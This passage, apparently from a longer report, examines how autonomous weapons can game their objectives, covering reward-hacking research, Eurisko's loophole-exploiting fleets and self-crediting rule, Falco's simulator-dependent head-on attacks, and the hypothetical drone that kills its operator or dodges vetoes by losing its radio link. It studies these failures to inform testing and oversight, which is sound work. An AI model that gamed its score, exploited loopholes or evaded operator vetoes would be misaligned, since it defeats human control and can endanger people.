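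One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but score only two of these. Whichever two they choose, utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level.

At the bridge, full optimisation lowers the starting value by only about 15 per cent, because effort on traffic cannot fall below zero and the square root gives stopped traffic a value of zero, not a negative one. But the drones could also kill the drivers, which is worse than stopping the traffic. If logarithms, which have no lowest value, replace the square roots, the starting value is 2.77. When the drones leave traffic only a hundredth of a unit and split the rest evenly, the total drops to −1.60, and it keeps falling as traffic's share shrinks. The damage a short list can do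 therefore depends more on how bad the worst omitted item can get than on how many items the list omits.

In one respect, the model's outcome is worse than what would happen in practice, because the robot in the model keeps raising its score until it can gain nothing more. Drones that waste effort at first could raise their score for some time by wasting less, without making traffic worse.

### How hard the system pushes

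The pattern in the table is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure to do well may cheat.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how common this is in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random and the worlds tiny, this percentage is not an estimate of how often a weapon's score would fail.

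In their geometric explanation, every possible policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy are two directions. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, a system that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When the system reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may reduce the true reward. Each new face changes the system's direction again and could have the same effect. The risk is smaller if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is small.

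Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to derive a rule for stopping training early. Designers set an upper limit on the angle, and training ends before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the designers believed, the rule may not protect them.

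Better proxies also help. Karwowski and colleagues describe experiments by Gao and others in which a language model optimised its score from a second model, which was trained to imitate a trusted score. Performance on the trusted score rose and then fell, but it fell less sharply when the second model was larger or had more training data.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the outcome of very strong optimisation depends on extreme cases. A proxy score equals the true goal plus some error. If plans of exceptional merit are more common than plans with very large errors, a very high score usually indicates a good plan, and optimising remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, optimising harder first becomes useless and then harmful. The staff could therefore use a score that is right about nearly every plan and still end up with a terrible plan, because the search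 favours the few plans that the score overrates most.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any limit on how much information a score can carry about what people want, some score within that limit does better than acting with no information, provided it is optimised with the right amount of pressure. Designers commonly limit the pressure by stopping training early or by keeping the policy close to an existing one. For the drones, the existing policy could be the way human pilots already fly such missions. But the proof only guarantees that a suitable level of pressure exists. To find that level, the staff would have to measure the true value, and they wrote a score because they couldn't measure it.

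### Scores that no system could game

A commander who doesn't know when to stop optimizing a score might prefer one that is safe however hard it is optimized. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if there are no two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score then never lowers the true reward.

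Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Roughly, a designer can safely omit details if together they matter no more than any single item on the list.

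Even the safe score fails if the robot can act partly at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, it scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0 but is worth 1, so the score ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including the partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives them all the same value. Drones that can divide their effort in any proportion are in a similar position.

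The problem is easier when the set of policies is fixed and finite. For any such set with real differences between its policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is not just the true ranking in another form. If the drones could choose only between the start and the modest shift, the staff's two-item score would rank them correctly, but adding full optimisation to the set would make the score hackable. The proof does not show that the score the staff write will be safe. Skalse and colleagues also admit that their definition may be too strict, because a hackable score need not lead to hacking. In 2022 they thought that designers had usually avoided hacking in practice.

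If the menu is open, the staff might try to write a much more detailed score. Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information it would need for a highly capable system that judges its actions purely by their outcomes. Their bound has this form:

> bits of information ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that the system could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* grows as safe outcomes become harder to distinguish from the rest. The system probably can't bring about any particular outcome in the environment it actually faces, so the score has to identify many safe alternatives, roughly 1/*p* of them. For software that maintains a company's code, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the score might have to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

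The basic bound assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other. That is hard to believe of the commander, who will dislike a second burning bus for the same reason as the first. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share a value and argue that the list would still be very long, but they treat the groups as unrelated to each other. The drones would also probably fly with a fixed policy. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective while in use, and they leave open when it would be safe. Their bound is a good reason for the staff to give up on a perfect score, but it is a poor guide to how long their list should be.

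Making the list longer can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward, so it gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step forever. If the staff added a fraction of a point for every minute that a drone kept a tank in view, the drones might follow tanks all morning and never fire.

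### What completes an unfinished order

People work under incomplete instructions all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a faulty reward with an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what follows from every action in every situation. People rarely manage to write one, because they cannot think of everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves conditions unstated. The parties probably do not expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

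Law and custom supply the terms that a contract leaves out. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. She walks around it, even though her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will ignore the vase.

The sergeant on the river bank has an incomplete contract too, but military law, training and the opinion of his comrades fill the gaps. A court could punish the staff for writing a reckless score, which gives them a reason to be careful, but it cannot add a missing term while the drones are in the air. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult such outside norms themselves. They think programming in a community's norms is as hopeless as writing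 a complete contract, because norms vary so much with the setting.

For jobs in which only some tasks can be measured, economists make the simpler suggestion that a fixed salary may work better than pay tied to results. If schools pay teachers according to test results, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that designers should sometimes weaken the reward for a measurable task, or leave it out. At the bridge, the staff could do this by capping the points for stopped vehicles, so that stopping more would add nothing to the score once the column turned back. Halving every number in the score would achieve nothing, because the same policy would still score highest.

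One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the robot leave every unlisted attribute as it was. Any increase in the score is then a real gain. If traffic keeps its four units, for example, the drones split the other five between tanks and bridge and reach a true value of 5.16. But a large and unknown set of things is difficult to protect, and sometimes protecting it is a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares whether the robot breaks the vase.

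The other remedy is to revise the score at regular intervals so that it lists whatever matters most at the time. At the start, extra effort adds value at a rate of 0.5 per unit if it goes into stopping vehicles and 0.25 if it goes into either of the other aims, so vehicles should come first. After the modest shift, vehicles and traffic have the same rate, about 0.32, so the staff should add traffic to the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome as long as some attributes matter more than others, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough between revisions. A wasteful robot might do enormous damage for a tiny increase in its score, and the only safe response to the worst such robot is to switch it off at once. In theory, using both remedies together leads to the best possible outcome.

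### Which of these conditions combat meets

These results come from proofs and small simulations, and none of them is about weapons. They apply at the bridge only if their conditions hold there.

A few parameters are enough if nothing else of value is within the weapon's reach. The CAPTOR mine came close to meeting this condition on the deep ocean floor. The bridge example does not meet it, because farmers and refugees use the same road as the tanks.

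A short list can also work if the things it omits cannot get much worse, and the staff can partly ensure this by using constraints to set minimum levels. Suppose they require the drones to keep at least 2.5 units of effort on traffic. Drones that fully optimise the two-item score will then choose (3.25, 3.25, 2.5), which has a true value of 5.19, almost the maximum, so one good constraint makes the short score safe even under full optimisation. However, the constraint also has to hold in practice, which Gabriel's warning about approximate compliance makes doubtful for a learned policy. The staff also cannot write it unless somebody thinks of traffic, and anything nobody thinks of will be missing from both the score and the constraints.

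Older weapons meet the condition of mild optimisation by default. The Harpy's parameters leave gaps, such as the radar beside a school, but the weapon does not search for ways to raise a score, so it is not driven to exploit those gaps. Payne's optimism about a few parameters is more reasonable for such weapons than for a system that has learned to maximise a score.

The staff could limit the manoeuvres available to a learning system or stop its training early. In war they have reasons not to, since a lightly trained drone may let tanks across and the enemy may be training its own systems as hard as it can. Weak optimisation is also less reassuring in a weapon than in the theory. Simple or random behaviour is safe in the conditions that Marklund and colleagues study, where their example is an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, but an untrained drone with missiles could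 kill people through incompetence alone.

Revising the score regularly requires a working radio link. If the enemy jams the link for six hours, the weapon keeps using the first score for that whole time, even if traffic becomes the commander's main concern in the meantime.

The score must also keep measuring what it measured in training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a measure and a goal does not show that maximising the measure will serve the goal. It also cautions that not every proxy turns harmful, but designers need to test a proxy under the pressures it will meet in use. In the models above, all the pressure comes from the system's own optimisation, but at the bridge some also comes from the enemy. If the simulator awarded a point for anything that looked like a tank and stopped moving, the enemy could tow plywood tanks up the approach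 road until the drones had no missiles left. The staff can train the drones to recognise known decoys, but the enemy can build new ones after training ends.

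## Unexpected solutions from tactical AI

An enemy who builds plywood tanks is looking for gaps in the specification, but the drones' own training can find gaps even without an enemy. A designer pictures a few plans, mostly ones she has seen pilots use. A drone that chooses among ten actions once a minute has ten billion possible sequences in ten minutes, and four drones together have 10⁴⁰. Training can't try them all, but it tries a great many and moves the drones' plans towards those that score well in the simulator. Unless somebody adds a check, this process doesn't test whether a plan resembles anything a pilot would do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that training may harm things missing from the score, but it doesn't identify which manoeuvre will do so.

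Payne returned to the subject in his 2021 book *I, Warbot*. According to *Warbots*, Emma Salisbury's review in War on the Rocks, he argues that machines excel at "exploratory" creativity, discovering new things by sheer computing power, but lack the "transformational" creativity that would take them beyond the original search parameters. If he is right, an unexpected solution was available as soon as the staff finished the specification, but they had not noticed it.

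### Innovations, loopholes and unwritten limits

Some unexpected solutions serve the commander's purpose by a method nobody had thought of. For example, if the approach road runs along a narrow embankment, the drones might learn to disable the leading tank there. That tank would block all the others, so the drones would need to fire only once.

A loophole is a solution that satisfies the specification as written but defeats its purpose. For example, if drones earn a point each time a vehicle stops, they might break a tank's track, wait for the crew to repair it, and break it again.

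Other solutions achieve the purpose but break a limit that whoever wrote the orders took for granted. The drones might learn to circle above a crowded market because enemy gunners will not shoot at them there. They would stop the tanks, and their orders would not forbid the tactic, because no pilot the staff had ever met would have considered it.

The commander would be pleased about the embankment and horrified about the market, but the same search produces both, and both satisfy the specification equally well.

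### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. Lenat's 1983 article *EURISKO* describes the results of applying it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so there were far too many combinations to search systematically. Tactics in battle mattered little, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

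The game's publishers had already built a detailed mathematical model to find the best design, and it convinced them that a fleet of about 20 giant ships was best. Lenat started Eurisko with a similar fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and armed with one huge gun. He also typed in 146 concepts, such as "armor" and "energy gun", which together specified the rules.

Eurisko then repeatedly altered a fleet, discarded illegal versions and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, proposed several general rules to explain the result, and tested them against earlier or new battles. The rules that survived guided the next alterations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the winning fleet emerged after about 10,000 battles. Every morning Lenat read the results,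 removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, though he said that all the innovative designs came from the program.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. Most other entrants brought about 20 lightly armoured ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about five of the enemy's, which left 81 against 15. The count was 70 against 11 after the second exchange and 46 against 1 after the fourth, and the fifth finished off the enemy. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing.

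The fleet also included a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile ship, which Eurisko had discovered by accident. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise awful fleet because nothing could hit it, round after round. Eurisko made such a ship standard, then designed a slow, unarmoured vessel solely to destroy opponents' lifeboats. Lenat needed the tiny ship only in the final. He pointed out to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave that ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle as often as necessary. The opponent checked this and surrendered.

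The organisers changed the rules. Housman's February 1982 draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, shows what worried them, and several of its proposals match features of Eurisko's fleet.

| Quirk in the 1981 rules | Use in Eurisko's fleet | Change in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ships could withdraw and repair quickly | The tiny ship holds the line while the others repair | No repairs in tournaments |
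| Some ships were statistically impossible to hit | The tiny ship itself | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| A lone weapon of its type wore down in steps when hit | One laser on most ships, only to absorb damage | A hit destroys most such weapons outright |
| A crew hit cut the crew to the next lower power of ten | Ships that needed 99 crew carried 101, so the first hit left 100 | None |

Lenat confirms that the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. According to Johnson, they announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Many of the old designs were useless or illegal, but some of Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still worked, including one that favoured solutions just short of an extreme. Eurisko produced a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour at all, and won again. This time the last opponent resigned without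 firing because of a ship with practically no defences. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

The rules that closed the loopholes had opened others, because each new rule interacted with a hundred pages of old ones. Even in the 1982 draft, a commenter warned that one proposed fix might cause disputes because of how it interacted with another part of the combat rules.

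Lenat openly said that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" rather than principles of naval design, which suited him because he wanted to win a tournament. A navy that used the same program to plan real ships would have received plans for crews of 101. It would have spotted that mistake, but it might well have believed the more impressive finding that many cheap missile ships beat a few expensive gunships. Housman complained that missiles in the game weighed nothing and never ran out, and that hits wore down the big guns too quickly for them to be worth their price. The missile ships' apparent advantage may therefore have come partly from the game's error in giving ammunition no weight.

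People found some of this without a computer. Housman complains in a draft about "designers" in general who bought single weapons to absorb damage, and Lenat reports that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Eurisko went further than the other players. Lenat thought its lack of common sense helped because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

Eurisko also found a loophole in its own scoring. It kept a number for the worth of each rule of thumb, and Johnson describes a new rule whose number kept climbing even though it did nothing useful. The rule searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Lenat caught it because he was watching the numbers and one seemed too good.

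### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

Unlike Eurisko, which designed fleets for battles decided by dice, the programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials did the fighting themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in a duel. In August 2020 the winning program, Falco, made by a small company called Heron Systems, fought a human F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won 5–0 without Banger firing a shot.

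According to Aviation Week's report on the contest, *DARPA* (2020), Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning over about five weeks and at least four billion training examples. Falco practised against a league of 102 other programs with different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and neural networks, so that it would learn to beat more than one opponent. It did not predict where either aircraft would go next. Unlike Banger, the programs could not learn during the contest.

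Falco's usual tactic was one that human pilots learn to avoid. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, it turned straight at the enemy, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In the earlier rounds against other programs, it had 213 kills and 16 losses. In training, American pilots must stay 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at angles greater than 135 degrees, which rules out the head-on shot. Keeping that distance prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in combat because a pilot who blows up an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

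The simulator did not enforce these training rules. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agent had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Banger told Aviation Week that the rules build habits, and that the program exploited his reluctance to fly where he might hit something.

The simulator also made the task easier by giving Falco perfect information about both aircraft. Falco had no gun and did damage by keeping the enemy inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, so Heron did not have to teach it when to fire. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, wondered whether Falco had really learned to fight. He said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that it might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

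So the head-on attack could belong to any of the three groups. If it works with a real gun and real sensors, it is an innovation, at least for an aircraft with nobody on board. If it depends on the cone and the perfect information, it exploits a loophole in the simulator. In an exercise with a pilot in either aircraft, it breaks a safety limit. The five victories are not enough to determine which description is right.

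People also found a fault in the trials early enough for Heron to work on it before the final. Heron's earlier agents had dropped below the minimum altitude, the "hard deck", in almost half of defensive situations. In the fifth duel, Banger took the fight down low to test whether the weakness remained, and Falco stayed above the limit.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

The flying programme that followed had to carry a safety pilot, who could take over at any moment. It used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, four groups of developers flew their programs on it at Edwards Air Force Base in California, against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

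TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) describes the other main safeguard, "safety trips" in the aircraft's software. These define how the aircraft may fly, help it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and restrict the use of weapons. They do for the X-62A roughly what Arkin's governor was meant to do for a drone, and they let engineers test a learned policy without fully trusting it. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software and reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

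In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock duels with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. The aircraft stayed at least 2,000 feet apart, 20 times the distance of Falco's nearest passes. If the reported 1,200 miles an hour was their closing speed, they could have covered that distance in little more than a second. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the duels. An official also said that the agents broke none of the training rules.

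That is encouraging, because the 2020 simulator lacked the same rules. Learned policies can apparently fly aggressively without crossing a known limit once people build it into the system. But 21 flights is a small sample, and the people reporting the success run the programme and have not said who won the duels. Colonel James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, acknowledged that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learning agents for systems that keep an aircraft in the air.

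The programme has since moved towards ordinary aircraft and imperfect information. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while it manoeuvred against a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. In tests during April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Relying on the sensor removed one of the advantages Falco had. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but the count comes from Lockheed Martin, which built the agent. The Test Pilot School also tested stricter safety rules that month, designed to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

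In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 from the operational fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot hand over control and take it back with a switch (DARPA, 2026). The next stage is combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. This is much closer to the bridge mission than a duel is, because the agents will have to deal with uncertain tracks and one another. Valpiani, by then a programme manager at DARPA, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

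### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story about a weapon exploiting its scoring system describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator could veto each attack, and the drone killed the operator because the vetoes reduced its score. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

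Newspapers around the world reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. His story is not evidence of what a trained drone has done, although agents built on language models have since actually acted outside their authorised scope.

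The thought experiment depends on three design choices. The score must count destroyed missile sites and ignore nearly everything else. The simulator must include an operator whom the drone's weapons can hit, since a program cannot learn to exploit something the simulator leaves out. Silence from the operator must also count as permission to fire, because otherwise the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator or wrecking the tower.

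The staff at the bridge face the same choice when they decide what the drones should do if the radio fails. Suppose they tell the drones to carry on, and headquarters sometimes refuses a shot. In training, drones that happen to fly behind the hills will lose the link, miss the refusals and score more, so they may learn to stay there. This is less dramatic than Hamilton's story but probably more likely. No drone would attack anyone on its own side, and the lost links would look like ordinary bad reception in the records.

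*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives further examples, such as a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire that attacks building sites and fireworks. These examples are also invented, so they help identify what to look for but don't show how often it happens. Among the cases here, Eurisko provides the clear evidence that a program will exploit a military simulation, though that simulation was a game with spaceships.

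### Can anyone sort the surprises beforehand?

Unexpected tactics can be useful because an enemy prepares for the tactics he has seen. Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleets before losing to them, and Banger himself said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot in real combat. One of Payne's three rules in *I, Warbot* is that a warbot should understand its commander's intentions "and work creatively to achieve them". If the staff forbid every tactic they have not foreseen, the weapon will be left with tactics the enemy can foresee too.

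But a tactic has to surprise only the enemy. Lenat knew what was in his fleet before the tournament, and Heron had watched Falco fly. If training ends before launch and the policy stays fixed, the staff can study its strange behaviours in rehearsal and keep the good ones. Recognising a forbidden act when they see it is much easier than listing every one in advance. The staff would not have thought to write a rule against hovering over the market, but they would object if they watched a drone do it.

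Testers need different evidence for each kind of surprise. They can expose a loophole in the simulator by changing the simulator, for instance by giving the missiles weight or making the sensors noisy, and checking whether the tactic still wins. Flying real aircraft is a stronger version of the same test. Recognising that a tactic breaks an unwritten limit takes somebody who knows the work, such as a pilot or a lawyer, and enough time to watch whole missions instead of reading the scores. The commander must decide whether the risk of an innovation is acceptable. She might approve a head-on pass by a drone but refuse it for an aircraft with a pilot.

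Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If the drones do something terrible in one mission out of a thousand, staff who watch 100 rehearsals have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. They would need to watch about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Software could watch them all, but someone would have to describe what it should flag, and nobody has done that for an unwritten limit. Colijn and Podar make this point against relying on tests: "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They go too far in concluding that nobody can reliably control such weapons, since a test can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, as the lone lifeboat revealed a flaw in the game, provided the fault occurs during the test and somebody notices it.

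Eurisko was also easier to check than the drones will be, because it produced a list of 96 ships that Lenat could read in full before the first battle. A drone's policy determines how it responds to whatever it meets, and the staff can see only its responses to the situations they stage. Banger went down to the hard deck hoping to find a situation that Heron had not fixed. The enemy at the bridge will look for such a situation too, and the staff can rehearse only for what they can guess he will try.

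## How accurately people's behaviour in war can be predicted

Almost every line of a specification depends on a prediction about people. A rule for engaging suspicious vehicles works only if the drones can tell who is hostile. The rule against firing near civilians works only if civilians stay out of the harm radius while the missile is in the air, yet a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds. A policy trained last month depends on the enemy still fighting the same way. The limits on damage depend on allies and the public tolerating whatever the drones do within them. If a village that has been sheltering the commander's patrols turns against her after one strike that stayed within her limit, the limit was wrong.

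Some predictions about people's behaviour in war are much safer than others. A car driving at 60 kilometres an hour on a straight road will very probably be 200 metres further on in 12 seconds, whoever is at the wheel. It is harder to predict what the driver intends to do when he reaches a bridge, and harder still to predict how people in his town will feel a month after a strike.

### What forecasting contests have found

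Some of the best evidence about individuals comes from peacetime. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a contest to find out how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular family. They gave 160 teams data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed several thousand American children since birth. The teams had to use data recorded up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction.

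Even the best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on their method, which suggests that more sophisticated algorithms would not have helped much.

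The teams were predicting six years ahead, and the drones need to predict only a few minutes ahead, which should be easier. But the teams had thousands of facts about each family, while a drone may have data on little more than the shape and speed of a driver's car.

For war itself, the longest-running public test is VIEWS, a forecasting system that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts but rarely tell the researchers how. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's latest contest, in which 13 teams entered 24 models. The models used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths in conflicts involving a state from July 2024 to June 2025. Some made forecasts for whole countries, and others for squares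 about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East.

The teams had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because a single number can mislead. A 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 gives an average of 1.2 deaths, which matches neither outcome. The main score measures how far the whole forecast is from the actual death toll, and lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent for no deaths and 10 per cent for 101 deaths scores 1.01 if nobody dies, but 81.81 if 101 people do. A forecast split evenly between no deaths and 120 scores 30 whether nobody dies or 120 people do. Since 87 per cent of the country-months and 99 per cent of the monthly figures for squares are zeros, a forecaster who always predicts peace can score well for a long time.

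In February 2025, part of the way through the forecast year, PRIO reported that a simple benchmark called Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and squares. Conflictology treats each of the past 12 months' death tolls in a place as equally likely for each month to come. For squares, the tree-based models in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) came closest to it. In an earlier VIEWS competition, where teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. Hegre and colleagues say that even very sophisticated models tend to fail to predict when fighting will break out in a peaceful place.

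Conflictology does well because violence mostly continues where it is already happening. PRIO expected the highest death tolls of 2026 in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts. An aid agency can use such a forecast to decide where to store food. It is much less useful to the staff, who already know there is a war and need to know what will happen on one road in six hours. They care most about sudden changes, which these models predict worst.

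### An AI wins a forecasting cup

Forecasts of public events have improved quickly since then. On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

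*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, shows how quickly opinion has changed. Its author, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August he thought they were close. He still called tournament wins "exhibition results" because such contests are not strict head-to-head trials. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that in a separate series of tests, a team of professionals had beaten the bots in every comparison up to that point.

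Machines can probably now forecast human affairs as well as people do, though this was still open to dispute in 2024. But a forecasting cup only ranks entrants against each other, so the winner's result does not show how accurate forecasts can get. Hindustan Times draws a comparison with weather forecasts, which become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and points out that nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for human affairs.

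The drones' task also differs from that of AI forecasters, which work by reading. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecaster given a question about the common cold had read 16 websites after two minutes and answered 7 per cent after five. Forecasters can use daily news coverage of elections and oil prices, but nobody has written about the man in the blue lorry, who will be on the bridge in 40 seconds. A forecaster in a contest can also stop at a probability, whereas a drone has to use its probability to decide whether to fire.

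Developers can also test a forecaster on past questions with known answers as often as they like, wiping its memory between runs. Few such answers are available for the bridge. If the drones destroy a car, the staff may never find out who was in it, and they are even less likely to learn what the drivers who crossed unharmed intended.

Many of the staff's questions are also conditional, such as what the column will do if the drones hit its first tank, or where the refugees will go if the drones close the road. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

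An AI forecaster could still help the staff write better parameters the evening before, for example by estimating how many refugees will use the road or how likely the relief force is to arrive late. But it could not identify which of the refugees' cars was carrying a missile.

### Most alarms will be false

Once the proper authority has declared enemy armour hostile, the drones don't have to infer a tank driver's intent. But suppose the enemy also sends fighters in ordinary cars and lorries, some to shoot at the drones and others to blow up the bridge. Because their vehicles look like everyone else's, the drones would have to infer hostile intent from behaviour, such as leaving the road or stopping for too long under the bridge.

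Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass during the six hours and 20 of them are hostile. The staff's detector catches 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 68 alarms and 19 are right, or 28 per cent. If the drones fired at every vehicle it flagged, they would hit 49 harmless ones. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the detector's error rates with the base rate, the share of all vehicles that are hostile:

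> P(hostile, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

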